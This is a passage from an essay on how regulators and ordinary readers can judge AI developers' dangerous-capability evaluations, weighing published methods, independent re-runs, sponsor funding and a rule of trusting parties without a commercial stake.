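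The review criticizes Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1 for relying heavily on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, though Anthropic had given outsiders a similar version to review for other dangers. These criticisms are reasons to hold Anthropic's conclusion less firmly, but they don't show it was wrong. They are about Mythos 5.1 and may not apply to the tests of Opus 5.5.

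### When others can check the method

The review could criticise one of Anthropic's tests in detail because Anthropic had published the conditions. In an RNA sequence design task, people were told to spend no more than two to three hours, while the model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a comparable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model.

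The cost comparison is rather weak, since a model might do with $50 of computing what takes a person all afternoon, or might fail however much computing it used. It would be more useful for Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger token budget, as the reviewers request. If the score stopped rising well before one million tokens, the complaint would be much weaker, and readers would not have to trust Anthropic's choice of budget.

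AgentStripes applies this principle to its published tests. A developer may run them, but the result's "integrity rests on the re-run rather than on the party". Suppose Marlow published its 20 simulated networks, its full harness and a record of every run, and two groups that wanted to embarrass Marlow repeated the test, one getting three break-ins and the other four. It would then hardly matter that the first score came from Marlow, and the regulator could concentrate on whether the networks resembled real ones.

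Outside checking can also improve the developer's own evidence. METR criticised the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. METR published both versions of its review and listed the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

The Hong trial is a harder case because few groups could afford to repeat it. Anthropic has supported a long laboratory trial in biology, possibly this one, so a reader should check the funding before treating the result as independent of AI companies. If they had paid for all of it, they might have influenced which models and tasks the researchers used, or been able to stop publication.

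Company money could not easily have changed the outcome after the fact, because the researchers had registered their plan in advance. Random assignment also made it unlikely that all the most able novices ended up in one group. Even with a company sponsor, a regulator would learn more from the trial about what novices could do with mid-2025 models than from an unpaid critic's opinion. The sponsor's interest would be a good reason to ask whether the tasks were fair and whether other trials had gone unpublished.

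The results that are easiest to check can be less relevant than others. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model cards it examined. According to the paper, benchmarks were the only evaluations then in use whose reported results readers could clearly interpret, partly because they usually come with example questions. But answering questions about viruses is a different task from growing one. A regulator that counted only the results it could check would give too much weight to written questions and too little to laboratory work.

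Secrecy creates a similar problem, because a developer can't responsibly publish every detail of a test about making weapons. Readers have to rely on someone who has seen the details, so it again matters who that person is and whether they can publish a bad result. A regulator with access to the details could learn more from the method itself and would need to rely less on the source.

### A simple rule for everyone else

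Most readers of a system card, such as a hospital buying an AI system or a journalist on a deadline, can't tell whether one million tokens was enough for a test, but they can often find out who ran it. In *I trust eval results from companies that do not sell the model*, a blog post written with the help of AI, Jankowski gives them a simple rule: trust organisations with no commercial stake in the model over its vendor and anyone the vendor funds.

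The case for such a rule is serious. It takes minutes to apply, and a developer can't use technical detail to get around it. Asking untrained readers to judge methods may only favour companies that write long, impressive reports. Even experts with checklists can't find everything that makes sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor, so a hospital's purchasing department seems unlikely to do better with an AI evaluation.

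But to apply the rule, someone has to decide who has a stake. Bansal and Maini (2024) warn in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that private evaluation companies can have financial incentives and conflicts of interest of their own, and can be biased even when they act in good faith. The rule also doesn't account for a result's age or which outcome would have served the developer's interest, the two factors that mattered most in the biology example.

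A slightly longer rule would avoid the worst of these mistakes. A reader could take a developer's admission that its model has a dangerous ability seriously at once, unless the developer is also using that ability to sell the model. They could treat the developer's reassurance as unconfirmed until someone free to publish a contrary result had tested the same model. A reader applying this rule to Opus 5.5 would accept that the model may help people with basic training and leave open whether it could help a team of experts develop something new.

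The rule is still crude because it would treat a careful developer's reassurance the same as a careless one's, and it might leave a safe model under suspicion for months because no qualified outsider had time to test it. Medicine reduces this problem by having panels read the trials so that doctors and patients don't have to. A similar panel for AI could publish its confidence in an answer and its reasons, and a hospital could rely on that instead of a rule about sources. The panel would also need to be independent, but readers would have to check that only once rather than for every new test.
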